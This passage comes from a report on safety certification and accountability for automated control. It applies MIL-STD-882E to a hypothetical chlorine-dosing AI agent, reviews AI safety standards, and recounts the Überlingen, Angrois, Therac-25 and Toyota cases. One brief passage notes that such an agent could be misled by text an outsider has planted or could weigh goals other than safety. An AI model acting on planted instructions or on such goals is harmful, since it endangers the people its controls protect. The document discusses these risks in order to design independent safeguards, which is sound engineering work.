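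The ladder of risk acceptance is weak near the bottom. MIL-STD-882E defines the program manager as the person with responsibility for a programme's objectives and authority to achieve them, and as accountable for credible reports on cost, schedule and performance. That list omits safety, yet the manager alone accepts medium risks. A hazard that could kill people counts as medium if the accident is improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. The decision to accept such a hazard is only as reliable as the estimate of that chance, and the standard itself assumes that nobody can estimate it well for software.

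### Classifying the water-plant agent

The Pentagon's rules don't cover a town's water plant, but their method can be applied to the hypothetical agent that doses chlorine there. Contaminated water killed seven people in Walkerton, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic and only the first column of the matrix applies.

Suppose the agent sends its dosing commands straight to the pumps while an operator monitors it. The category then depends on whether anything independent can detect a bad dose and stop it before the water leaves the plant. If the agent and the operator rely on the same chlorine meter, a fouled meter gives them both a wrong reading, and the laboratory results arrive too late. Nobody can intervene in time, so the agent is in category 1. The managers could add a second meter of a different design and connect it to a conventional shut-off valve that the agent cannot command.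 If the valve closes soon enough, the agent moves to category 2.

Both categories give an index of 1 for a catastrophic hazard. Fitting the valve makes the town safer, but the managers must still have the requirements, architecture, design and code analysed and the agent tested in depth.

Now suppose the agent only proposes each dose, and nothing happens until the operator approves it. The operator's approval meets one requirement of category 3, that a person complete the command. Category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and the plant has two such conditions, too little chlorine and too much. If the operator approves doses by looking at the agent's own meter, the arrangement lacks those safeguards, so it fits category 2 at best and its index is still 1. If the plant also has the safeguards, the agent reaches category 3 and index 2.

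| Arrangement | Category | Index | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent doses alone, one shared meter | 1 | 1 | High |
| Agent doses alone, independent meter and shut-off valve | 2 | 1 | High |
| Operator approves each dose, one shared meter | 2 at best | 1 | High |
| Operator approves each dose, redundant independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | Serious |

Human approval helps the managers only when it is combined with good safeguards. The combination lets them skip the analysis of the code, and it lowers the rank of the official who would have to accept unfinished work. In a town, the decision to accept it might move from the council to the head of the water utility.

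The approver does not have to be accountable either. MIL-STD-882E does not define "control entity", so on the wording alone a second program could complete the agent's commands. The category depends on whether something else stands between the software and the accident.

Other parts of the standard give different weight to human action. An appendix of optional guidance grades the risk from a software defect by counting the barriers that remain when the defect appears. For a catastrophic or critical accident, no remaining barrier means high risk, one means serious, two mean medium and three mean low. An independent interlock and a human action each count as one barrier. In the mandatory text, the Department of Defense ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness, with procedures and training last, after engineered devices and warnings. It advises against relying on procedures and training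 alone where people could die.

The plant's managers could count the shut-off valve and the approving operator as two barriers and call the risk medium. But if the fault is a fouled meter that the operator also reads, the operator's approval won't catch it, and the valve is the only barrier. The risk is then serious, and someone more senior should be the one to accept it.

The classification so far covers only dosing. Engineers assign a control category to each software function, so the method, like STPA's four-way check, needs a list of what the software can do. If the agent also has a terminal, the operator who approves doses does not see the commands it runs there. A cautious analyst would have to classify the whole agent by the most dangerous command its tools allow, and removing the tools would be easier.

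### Where learned systems strain the method

All these standards assume that somebody can write down what the software should do before anyone builds it. The National Academies describe the usual process as a V, with requirements and design running down one side and testing and acceptance up the other. An independent checker can then compare the software with the written requirements, and the person who signs off on it can point to that comparison.

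Developers of a learned system collect examples or set up rewards, and training produces the behaviour. The managers of the water plant can write a firm requirement for the chlorine level, but not a complete one for how an agent should interpret a maintenance note or respond to an alarm it has never seen. That difficulty may be the reason for buying an agent.

Code analysis is the one task that separates index 1 from index 2 in MIL-STD-882E. Even if done perfectly, it may reveal little about what an agent that runs on a large language model will do. In a conventional controller, the code contains the behaviour, so a reviewer can find the line that opens a valve. The agent's code mostly loads the model and passes text and commands back and forth, while the agent's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no reviewer can read as rules.

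Testing alone is not enough when failures must be very rare. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance of *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/*p* consecutive demands without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands as an example of "rarely", and showing that with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free demands. An agent that sets a dose every minute makes about 526,000 decisions a year, so it would have to run without failure for nearly six years, in conditions like those it will meet later and with no changes to the model.

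Many computer-controlled systems must be far more reliable than that. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on assurance for critical computer systems, say the typical requirement is less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers meet such requirements by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning today because the inner workings of a trained model are opaque.

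One proposal is to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure in the ordinary way, as developers have long done with bought-in software of uncertain origin. At the water plant, the independent meter and shut-off valve serve this purpose. The agent can look for the best dose, but the conventional equipment is responsible for keeping chlorine within its limits, and the old standards apply to that equipment in full.

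The paper acknowledges that this approach is limited because a guard has to perceive the danger. For a self-driving car, the danger may be a pedestrian, whom only another learned system can recognise. The paper suggests layers of different guards, with conventional ones at the bottom where possible. A chlorine plant is easier because a simple instrument can measure the quantity that matters. An agent that can do many things needs a guard for each hazardous one, so somebody must still identify the hazards.

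Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby think both approaches have merit and many systems will need some of each, but they complain that work on trustworthy models often fails to assess realistically what harm is possible and how much confidence is necessary. If an agent is well guarded, the official who has to accept the risk can rely on evidence about the guard; otherwise, the official is accepting a risk that nobody has been able to measure.

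If the agent causes harm, Matthias's responsibility gap is only partial, because the official knew the evidence was thin and could have refused to sign. The signature therefore still has some value, although much of its value in conventional engineering came from the checks behind it.

Mutuel (2024) warned that current safety requirements are "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems" in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The office had begun revising its own software safety regulation. The parts it marked for change included the criteria for severity and control authority and its method for deciding how much work a function needs, which are the main steps in the classification above.

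Mutuel also lists the tasks that safety staff now have during a learned system's life. They include identifying hazards in the training data, making sure that training covers situations that matter for safety, limiting how far developers may prune a finished model, and keeping the models used for training and for testing independent of each other. The older standards required the checker to be independent of the author. For learned systems, the data or simulations used for testing must also be independent of those used for training, because a model that has learned the wrong thing will pass a test that resembles its training too closely. Mutuel recommends STPA as a supplement to existing hazard analysis, but not as a complete solution.

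### What the standards bodies have done

The Pentagon has been slow to revise its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group of the military services had found 62 gaps in the standard and had yet to decide whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. Keeping it would lead to a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, and then another. Mutuel lists machine learning among the subjects for 882F. The last change, in September 2023, covered harm to civilians, and the online standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists that version as current in *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In the meantime, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from the car industry because MIL-STD-882E offers little guidance on which safeguards suit each grade of risk.

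On the civilian side, ISO and IEC published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. Its writers sort AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, developers can meet the existing safety standards.
- In Class II, they cannot meet them fully, but other known methods can make up the difference.
- In Class III, no such set of methods is known.

A simple formula for predicting the required chlorine dose, fitted to the plant's records, could fall into Class I. A large language model agent that chooses its own actions probably belongs in Class III, which is a reason to put the safety function elsewhere. The report gives advice, not requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been writing requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In 2025 it was still in draft, and IEC was still preparing a third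 edition of IEC 61508.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives carmakers guidance on AI safety. A developer who follows it derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manages the training data through a separate life cycle, and argues from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. The document supplements ISO 26262 and builds on ISO 21448, which covers harm that cars cause when no part has failed. People still write the argument and others review it, but a statistical argument about the model's errors partly replaces checking the software line by line against its requirements.

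The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 that extends the V-shaped development process into a W. The added steps set requirements for the data and the learning process, and check the trained model against them. EASA published draft specifications for comment in late 2025. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, was still drafting a standard for airborne machine learning that year.

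EASA divides AI applications into three levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works with them as a team. At Level 3 it acts largely on its own, either with a person able to override it (3A) or without one (3B). EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. Mutuel uses the same scale and expects the Army's safety staff to receive systems up to Level 3A. A water-plant agent that doses the water by itself, with an operator standing by to switch it off, would also be at Level 3A.

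## When has automation been preferred to an accountable human?

Air traffic controllers, reactor operators and train drivers can lose their licences or go to prison over a serious mistake. In each of these jobs, engineers or regulators have given one safety duty to a machine, even though a trained and accountable person was there to do it.

### Collision avoidance in the air

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup in case they fail. The United States made TCAS compulsory on larger airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

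About once a second, an aircraft's TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. It uses the replies to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed, and to estimate the seconds remaining before the closest approach. When that time gets short, it issues a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew. If the aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory, typically with 15 to 35 seconds left, which orders the crew to climb or descend and shows the vertical speed to fly. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

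The pilots then have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre. The machine makes the decision and a person carries it out, whereas usually a person approves what a machine proposes.

The main reason to prefer the automated collision avoidance system TCAS to an air traffic controller is speed. A controller has to notice the conflict between two aircraft, work out a solution and explain it by radio, often while handling other traffic. Two crews who can see each other might both decide to dive. TCAS only handles collision avoidance, and it chooses compatible directions for the two aircraft almost at once.

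Engineers could also check the system thoroughly in advance. In the early 1990s, Leveson's research group wrote a formal specification of its logic for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The specification listed the states the system could be in and the exact conditions for moving between them, so reviewers could look for gaps. Engineers also tested the logic on large numbers of simulated encounters. But the specification did not cover the rules for the people working with the system, which turned out in 2002 to be inconsistent.

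#### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona while a Boeing 757 freighter flew from Bergamo to Brussels, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Their paths crossed at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, Peter Nielsen of the Swiss company Skyguide, was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late.

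The controller, Nielsen, told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew began to do so within seven seconds, as Learmount reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. Then their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) ordered a climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Nielsen repeated his instruction seven seconds later, which may have settled the matter. The Boeing's crew had meanwhile followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS called for a faster climb eight seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

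The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, with the Tupolev climbing and the Boeing descending, or if both had followed Nielsen, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing staying level. In STAMP's terms, the Tupolev had two controllers giving it opposite commands, and Nielsen's screen did not show him what TCAS had ordered.

The Tupolev's crew had inconsistent guidance on whether to follow TCAS. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, pointed out that TCAS is designed for pilots always to follow its resolution advisories. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* and its other coverage of the inquiry show that the Tupolev's flight manual, Russian regulations and even the manufacturer's guidance conflicted with this. The BFU also found the international rules ambiguous. American rules already put TCAS first,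 and Albright (2012), in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, thinks Americans were therefore unfair to blame the Russian pilots. He describes a similar conflict over Japan in January 2001, when two airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these rules, required pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A later version of the software was better at reversing an advisory when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

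Under ICAO's procedures, a controller also stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory. Nobody else takes over that responsibility. For perhaps half a minute, two electronic units with no duty of care have the task of keeping the aircraft apart. The pilots remain responsible for flying, the airlines for training them, and the manufacturer and regulators for the units' logic.

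In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. Skyguide had accepted the BFU's criticism of its training and safety management. In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev killed Nielsen at his home, an extreme case of the misplaced punishment that worried Danaher.

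Victims' families also sued the machine's manufacturers, Honeywell and ACSS, for supplying a defective product, first in the United States and then in Spain. Courts in Barcelona held the companies liable, and so did the Spanish Supreme Court in 2015.

### Automatic shutdown in reactors

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as power, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down (a "trip" or "scram") if one of them passes a set limit. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power cut has the same effect. Many plants have four separate sets of sensors and trip the reactor when any two register a value past the limit, so one bad sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

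The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria require a reactor's protection system to start protective action automatically, to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state, and to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in one does not disable the other. The IEEE 603 standard adds that a protective action must run to completion once begun, and that only a deliberate act by an operator may return the system to normal. This prevents a brief dip in a reading or an operator's momentary doubt from stopping an emergency sequence halfway.

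Designers must also show that the plant can survive its worst foreseeable accidents. In that analysis they initially "take no credit" for operators, meaning they assume that nobody does anything useful until a fixed time has passed, commonly 30 minutes in Europe and often 10 in older American analyses. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

Automation has sometimes been preferred in the first minutes of an accident because operators under stress face many alarms at once and may misread what is happening or have other goals in mind. This reason applies whether or not the operators are accountable. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators had been trained not to let a vessel called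 the pressuriser fill with water, so when they saw its level rising, they cut back the pumps. Roughly half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the pumps running.

The completion rule did not save the plant, because the operators intervened on purpose and the designers had left them able to. Operators need some control, since a pump may start when it isn't needed. The designers' compromise is to let operators interfere, but only deliberately.

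Automatic shutdown also depends on someone having checked that the state it puts the reactor in is safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, the crew had disabled several automatic protections for a test, and when they pressed the shutdown button, the control rods briefly increased the power in part of the core because of their design. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. Their fuel kept producing heat and had to be cooled to stay safe, but the tsunami cut the power for cooling.

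A protection system is easier to test than most controllers. Technicians can feed a false high reading into one set of sensors while the others guard the reactor, and see whether it trips. It also doesn't need to be as reliable as a system that acts all the time. If a plant needs its protection system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands means one failure in 10,000 years. By the arithmetic of the previous section, testers would need about 30,000 demands without a failure to support that figure, compared with billions for a flight control system. Even so, the designers of Britain's Sizewell B reactor added a second protection system that used no software to back up the one that did.

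A nuclear plant's safety in the first minutes of an accident no longer depends on its individual operators, but they still need licences, and the company that runs the plant stays answerable. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, which many countries have joined, that company must pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault.

### A curve left to the driver

Automatic train protection brakes a speeding train if the driver doesn't. It makes up for lapses of attention, and stopping the train is usually safe. The European system, ERTMS, checks the speed continuously. An expert told the lower house of Spain's parliament that the country's older system, ASFA, warns the driver at certain points and checks the speed only near signals. In his view, this left the driver as the only safeguard at the Angrois curve, just outside Santiago de Compostela.

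The curve had a limit of 80 km/h and came after a long stretch where trains could run at 200 km/h. ERTMS was planned to extend all the way into Santiago station, but the designers ended it about four kilometres before the curve because the track gauge was changed during construction, according to CIAF's *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), the final report of Spain's rail accident commission.

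The trains then lost ERTMS on the rest of the line too. New trains entered service in June 2012, and their on-board version of ERTMS was incompatible with the trackside version. Tests that February had missed the problem. In one fault, a train failed to read a group of beacons and ran for a fifth of the route with neither ERTMS nor ASFA protecting it. The train company, Renfe, asked to go back to ASFA, and the track company, Adif, agreed two days later.

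The line's safety documents required drivers of trains running under ASFA to obey the table of speed limits, and described the risk as "exported" to the driver.

On 24 July 2013, the conductor of a train from Madrid phoned the driver, Francisco Garzón, to ask whether the train would fit on a side track at a later station, so that a family could get off more easily. During the 100-second call, the train travelled 5.5 kilometres and passed the signal where Garzón normally started to brake. He applied the emergency brake about 200 metres before a curve, but the train derailed at 179 km/h, killing 80 people.

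The train's equipment checked that Garzón was alert and keeping to the line's top speed, but it did not check his speed into the curve. He had to keep pressing a pedal to show that he was alert, and the recorder picked up several presses during the call. Earlier in the journey, ASFA had sounded a warning twice because he had slightly exceeded 200 km/h.

CIAF found that the train had been speeding and that the call had contributed by distracting Garzón. It also concluded that ERTMS would not have slowed the train for the curve even if it had been switched on, because the system ended too early. Garzón would have had to acknowledge leaving the system, which might have drawn his attention back to his driving. An ASFA beacon before the curve, set to brake a speeding train, would have been a more direct remedy.

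#### Who answered for it

In July 2024, a judge in Santiago convicted Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of traffic safety, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. According to Crónica Económica, she noted that the line's builders had planned to use ERTMS to protect against speeding, and that Adif had not assessed the risk of using ASFA instead. The prosecutors initially sought convictions for both men, but by the end of the trial they asked for Cortabitarte's acquittal, according to infoLibre's *La Audiencia de A Coruña absuelve al ex jefe de seguridad*.

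The appeal court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte in January 2026 and upheld Garzón's sentence, according to El País' *La Audiencia de A Coruña exculpa al cargo de Adif condenado* (2026). Two of the three judges found no specific action that Cortabitarte had been obliged to take but hadn't. They were also not persuaded that a different risk assessment would almost certainly have prevented the derailment (López Carbia, *Absuelven al exdirector de Seguridad de ADIF por el accidente de Angrois*, 2026). The third judge dissented, writing that the railway had knowingly transferred the whole risk of the curve to the driver. The ruling cannot be appealed to the Supreme Court. Renfe's insurer must pay more than 22 million euros to the victims and their families.

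Garzón has not gone to prison so far. In October 2026, the judge who convicted him suspended the sentence while the government considers a pardon. She favours a pardon that would keep him out of prison, and prosecutors support a partial one, according to Libertad Digital's *La juez suspende la entrada en prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (2026).

According to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026), the courts found defects in the line but could not attribute them to the only official on trial, and several judges complained that culprits were hard to find because the railway was divided among many bodies. This is an example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, though no machine-learning system was involved.

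Garzón could be held accountable, and because he sat at the front of the train, his own safety gave him an even stronger reason to brake than the threat of punishment. Neither helped when he lost track of where he was, and the railway had given him another task, a phone call, at the wrong moment. The appeal court called the phone call completely unnecessary, but infoLibre reports that he was obliged to answer it. A later section discusses whether the threat of punishment works better against deliberate risk-taking.

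Before Angrois, the railway already had reason to doubt that drivers alone could keep trains to safe speeds on curves. Between 2008 and early 2013, CIAF investigated six derailments on curves that trains entered too fast. None of the curves had ASFA beacons, because the rules did not require them, and CIAF's recommendations mostly concerned drivers' behaviour. A week after Angrois, it recommended installing beacons that brake the train. By March 2014, they were in place at 122 points where the speed limit fell sharply. Drivers are still responsible for their speed, but a simple automatic system now backs them up at those points.

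### What these machines share, and what an AI agent lacks

All three machines have a narrow function, a testable specification and a safe state known in advance. An AI agent in charge of chlorine at the water plant compares with them as follows.

| Machine | Function | Test | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Choose climb or descend for one encounter | Simulated encounters | Aircraft apart vertically, then back to their assigned levels |
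| Reactor protection | Shut down and start cooling when a reading passes a limit | False readings, one set of sensors at a time | Rods in the core and cooling running |
| Train protection | Brake when a train is too fast | Runs above the limit | Usually a stopped train |
| AI agent limited to dosing | Set the chlorine dose | Chlorine level testable, response to unusual inputs only sampled | Outlet valve shut, while stored water lasts |
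| AI agent with a terminal | Anything the terminal allows | No complete list of actions to test | Depends on what the agent has changed |

The agent with a terminal lacks all three features. The agent limited to dosing has a narrow function and a safe state that can only be temporary, because a town also needs water for drinking and firefighting. It still lacks a complete specification to test against, as explained in the previous section.

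Speed and vigilance are reasons to prefer an AI agent too, since it can check the meter every few seconds all night. It is less certain to be free of conflicting goals. A reactor's protection system has no information about the price of electricity, and a braking beacon cannot be distracted by a phone call. But managers buy an AI agent partly because it can weigh several things at once, such as safety, the cost of chemicals and staff requests. An agent that reads messages can also be distracted by one, or misled by text that an outsider has planted.

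The machines also differ from the agent in their place in the control structure. TCAS works independently of the air traffic controllers it backs up, and the reactor's protection system is separate from the equipment that runs the reactor day to day. Each acts only when a limit is reached. The agent sets the dose all day, and if its managers also rely on it to notice when the dose is wrong, nothing independent remains to catch its mistakes. The record of these machines therefore supports giving a safety duty to the plant's shut-off valve more than to the agent.

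## Who answered for Therac-25, Toyota's unintended acceleration and Boeing's MCAS?

TCAS and the reactor protection system each back up another controller. No independent machine backed up the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, or of MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, and people died when it went wrong. Engineers still dispute whether Toyota's electronic throttle also failed. Nobody could punish the software, so patients, passengers, regulators and prosecutors pursued the companies that had relied on it, and occasionally an individual employee or driver.

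### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, supplied eleven Therac-25 machines to cancer clinics in the United States and Canada. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated tumours near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A rotating turntable carried the filter for X-rays and the magnets that spread the beam for electrons. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the stronger beam came on, the patient got a huge overdose. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, calls this the basic hazard of machines with two modes.

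The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that kept the beam off when something was out of place. AECL left many of these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to move the turntable, check its position and hold back the beam. According to Leveson and Turner, the company's 1983 safety analysis apparently excluded the software, on the assumption that testing had dealt with programming errors. The analysts put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the figure.

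#### Eight seconds in Tyler

In a race condition, a program's result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. The Therac-25 had one that only a fast typist could trigger. In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields.

The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but it cleared a flag too early and stopped checking after the first step. One task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, but another had already loaded the beam settings for X-rays and did not update them. No part of the program compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

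The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading far below the prescribed dose, because the beam had been so intense that it saturated the instruments measuring it. Operators often saw harmless stops; at another clinic, a therapist counted about 40 on some days. The Tyler operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again while her patient was getting up to look for help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a spot about a centimetre across, instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed. He died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient, who died within a month.

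#### The 256th pass in Yakima

The overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times, and each pass checked the turntable only if a certain variable was not zero. The programmer could have set this variable to a fixed nonzero number, but had each pass add one to it instead. The variable occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

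The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment. The turntable was still in the position used to align the patient with a light, so the full beam came on with nothing to filter or spread it. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications of the overdose. AECL corrected the software by setting the variable to a fixed value on every pass.

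The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers whenever a new class began to use it. The school's physicist, Frank Borger, worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug, and that the machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off every time. The same bug killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked hardware interlocks. This is strong evidence that the danger came more from how the safety duty was allocated than from the bug.

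#### What AECL did, and what it paid

AECL had several chances to discover the Therac-25's dangers before the overdoses killed anyone. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, they suspected a faulty switch. They never reproduced the fault, yet AECL claimed its modification had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one, but AECL did not fit the device.

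When staff at Yakima reported a strange burn on a patient in early 1986, a year before the fatal overdose there, AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton, and the patient in Georgia had filed a lawsuit. In Tyler, a company engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. AECL had not reproduced Malfunction 54, but Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, practised the typing with the operator until he could produce it at will.

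The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the Therac-25 onto the market under a procedure that only required AECL to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Its rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, though hospitals might have noticed them sooner. After Texas health officials alerted it to the Tyler accidents, the FDA rejected a letter in which AECL had told clinics to pull the cap off the "up" key and tape over the switch underneath, without explaining the danger. In May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan of corrections, which went through five revisions. After the 1987 overdose in Yakima, it had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment until the company had finished the corrections. The final plan included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and the independent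 turntable sensor that the Canadians had wanted since 1985.

AECL settled the Georgia lawsuit and the one over the 1987 death in Yakima out of court. Leveson and Turner mention no fine or prosecution. One programmer wrote most of the software over several years and left the company in 1986. AECL employees who testified in a lawsuit could not describe his training. Much of the evidence comes from sworn testimony that only a lawsuit could have compelled, but Leveson and Turner also complain that fear of liability makes it hard to find out the details of serious engineering mistakes.

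They mainly recommended that engineers never make software solely responsible for safety. Thirty years after the accidents, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) found that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and that investigators were still blaming operators for design flaws.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's cable with pedal sensors, a computer and a small motor. The computer's software had to open the throttle only as far as the driver asked and reduce power if it detected a fault.

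Complaints about sudden acceleration increased over the following years. In August 2009, an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family died near San Diego in a borrowed Lexus after a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because the mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Neither defect involved software, but critics suspected that software had caused other accidents.

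#### The findings of 2011

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), initially concluded that the electronic throttle was not responsible, but it also asked NASA to study the question, according to Edmunds' *NASA says vehicle electronic throttles safe*. The US Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011. Michael Kirsch, a principal engineer at NASA, said his team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Investigators had found no mechanical cause beyond the sticking and trapped pedals they already knew about.

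Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood made a much stronger claim than NASA's engineers had. He declared that there was no electronic cause, "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. In their 177-page report, the engineers had cautioned that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not show that there could not be one.

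Toyota told WardsAuto that the findings should end speculation about a system whose design, it said, ensured that uncommanded acceleration could not occur. But Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to determine how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

#### Bookout v. Toyota

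In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when, by her account, her 2005 Camry would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left a long skid mark before hitting an embankment. The crash injured her badly and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code. One task in the program calculated the throttle angle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch errors. Barr testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop this task while the rest of the program continued, which would leave the throttle at its last setting and stop those checks. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's main memory was protected against such corruption. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised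 how Toyota had developed the software, including its use of thousands of variables that any part of the program could change.

Barr thought a software fault was more likely than not to have caused the crash. He had no record of the fault, because the failure he described would have left no trace. Toyota argued that nobody had found this fault in Bookout's car or in any other on the road, and said she had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

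Even after the verdict, an electronic cause is neither proven nor excluded. Jurors in a civil case decide what probably happened in one crash, and the evidence against the software was an account of how it could fail. NASA searched for a fault and didn't find one, but that doesn't show that none exists. Twenty years earlier, Leveson and Turner had explained that without a record of the program's internal state, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave a false reading, the software issued a wrong command or a motor misbehaved by itself. In 2011 the Transportation Department considered requiring a data recorder in every passenger vehicle and a brake override, which cuts the engine's power when the driver brakes. The override would protect a driver whatever had opened the throttle, so it would work without settling the cause.

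#### What Toyota paid for

NHTSA could have learned about the floor mats and pedals sooner if Toyota had been open with the regulator. In 2010, NHTSA fined the company nearly $16.4 million for reporting defects too late. In March 2014, federal prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud and agreed to defer the prosecution in return for a $1.2 billion penalty, then the largest criminal penalty against a carmaker in the United States. Toyota also had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

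Toyota admitted that it had misled the public by claiming to have fixed the cause of the trapped pedals while knowing that other models had the same problem. When it learned that some pedals could stick, it cancelled a design change for American cars so that the regulator would not find out, and told staff and the supplier not to put the cancellation in writing. The statement of facts contained no allegation about the electronic throttle. The largest sanction was therefore for lying about mats and pedals, and the only jury to blame the software for a death awarded $3 million. The judge who approved the agreement said he hoped prosecutors would go on to pursue the people responsible, but they charged no individual at Toyota, and the court dismissed the charge against the company in 2017.

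#### Koua Fong Lee

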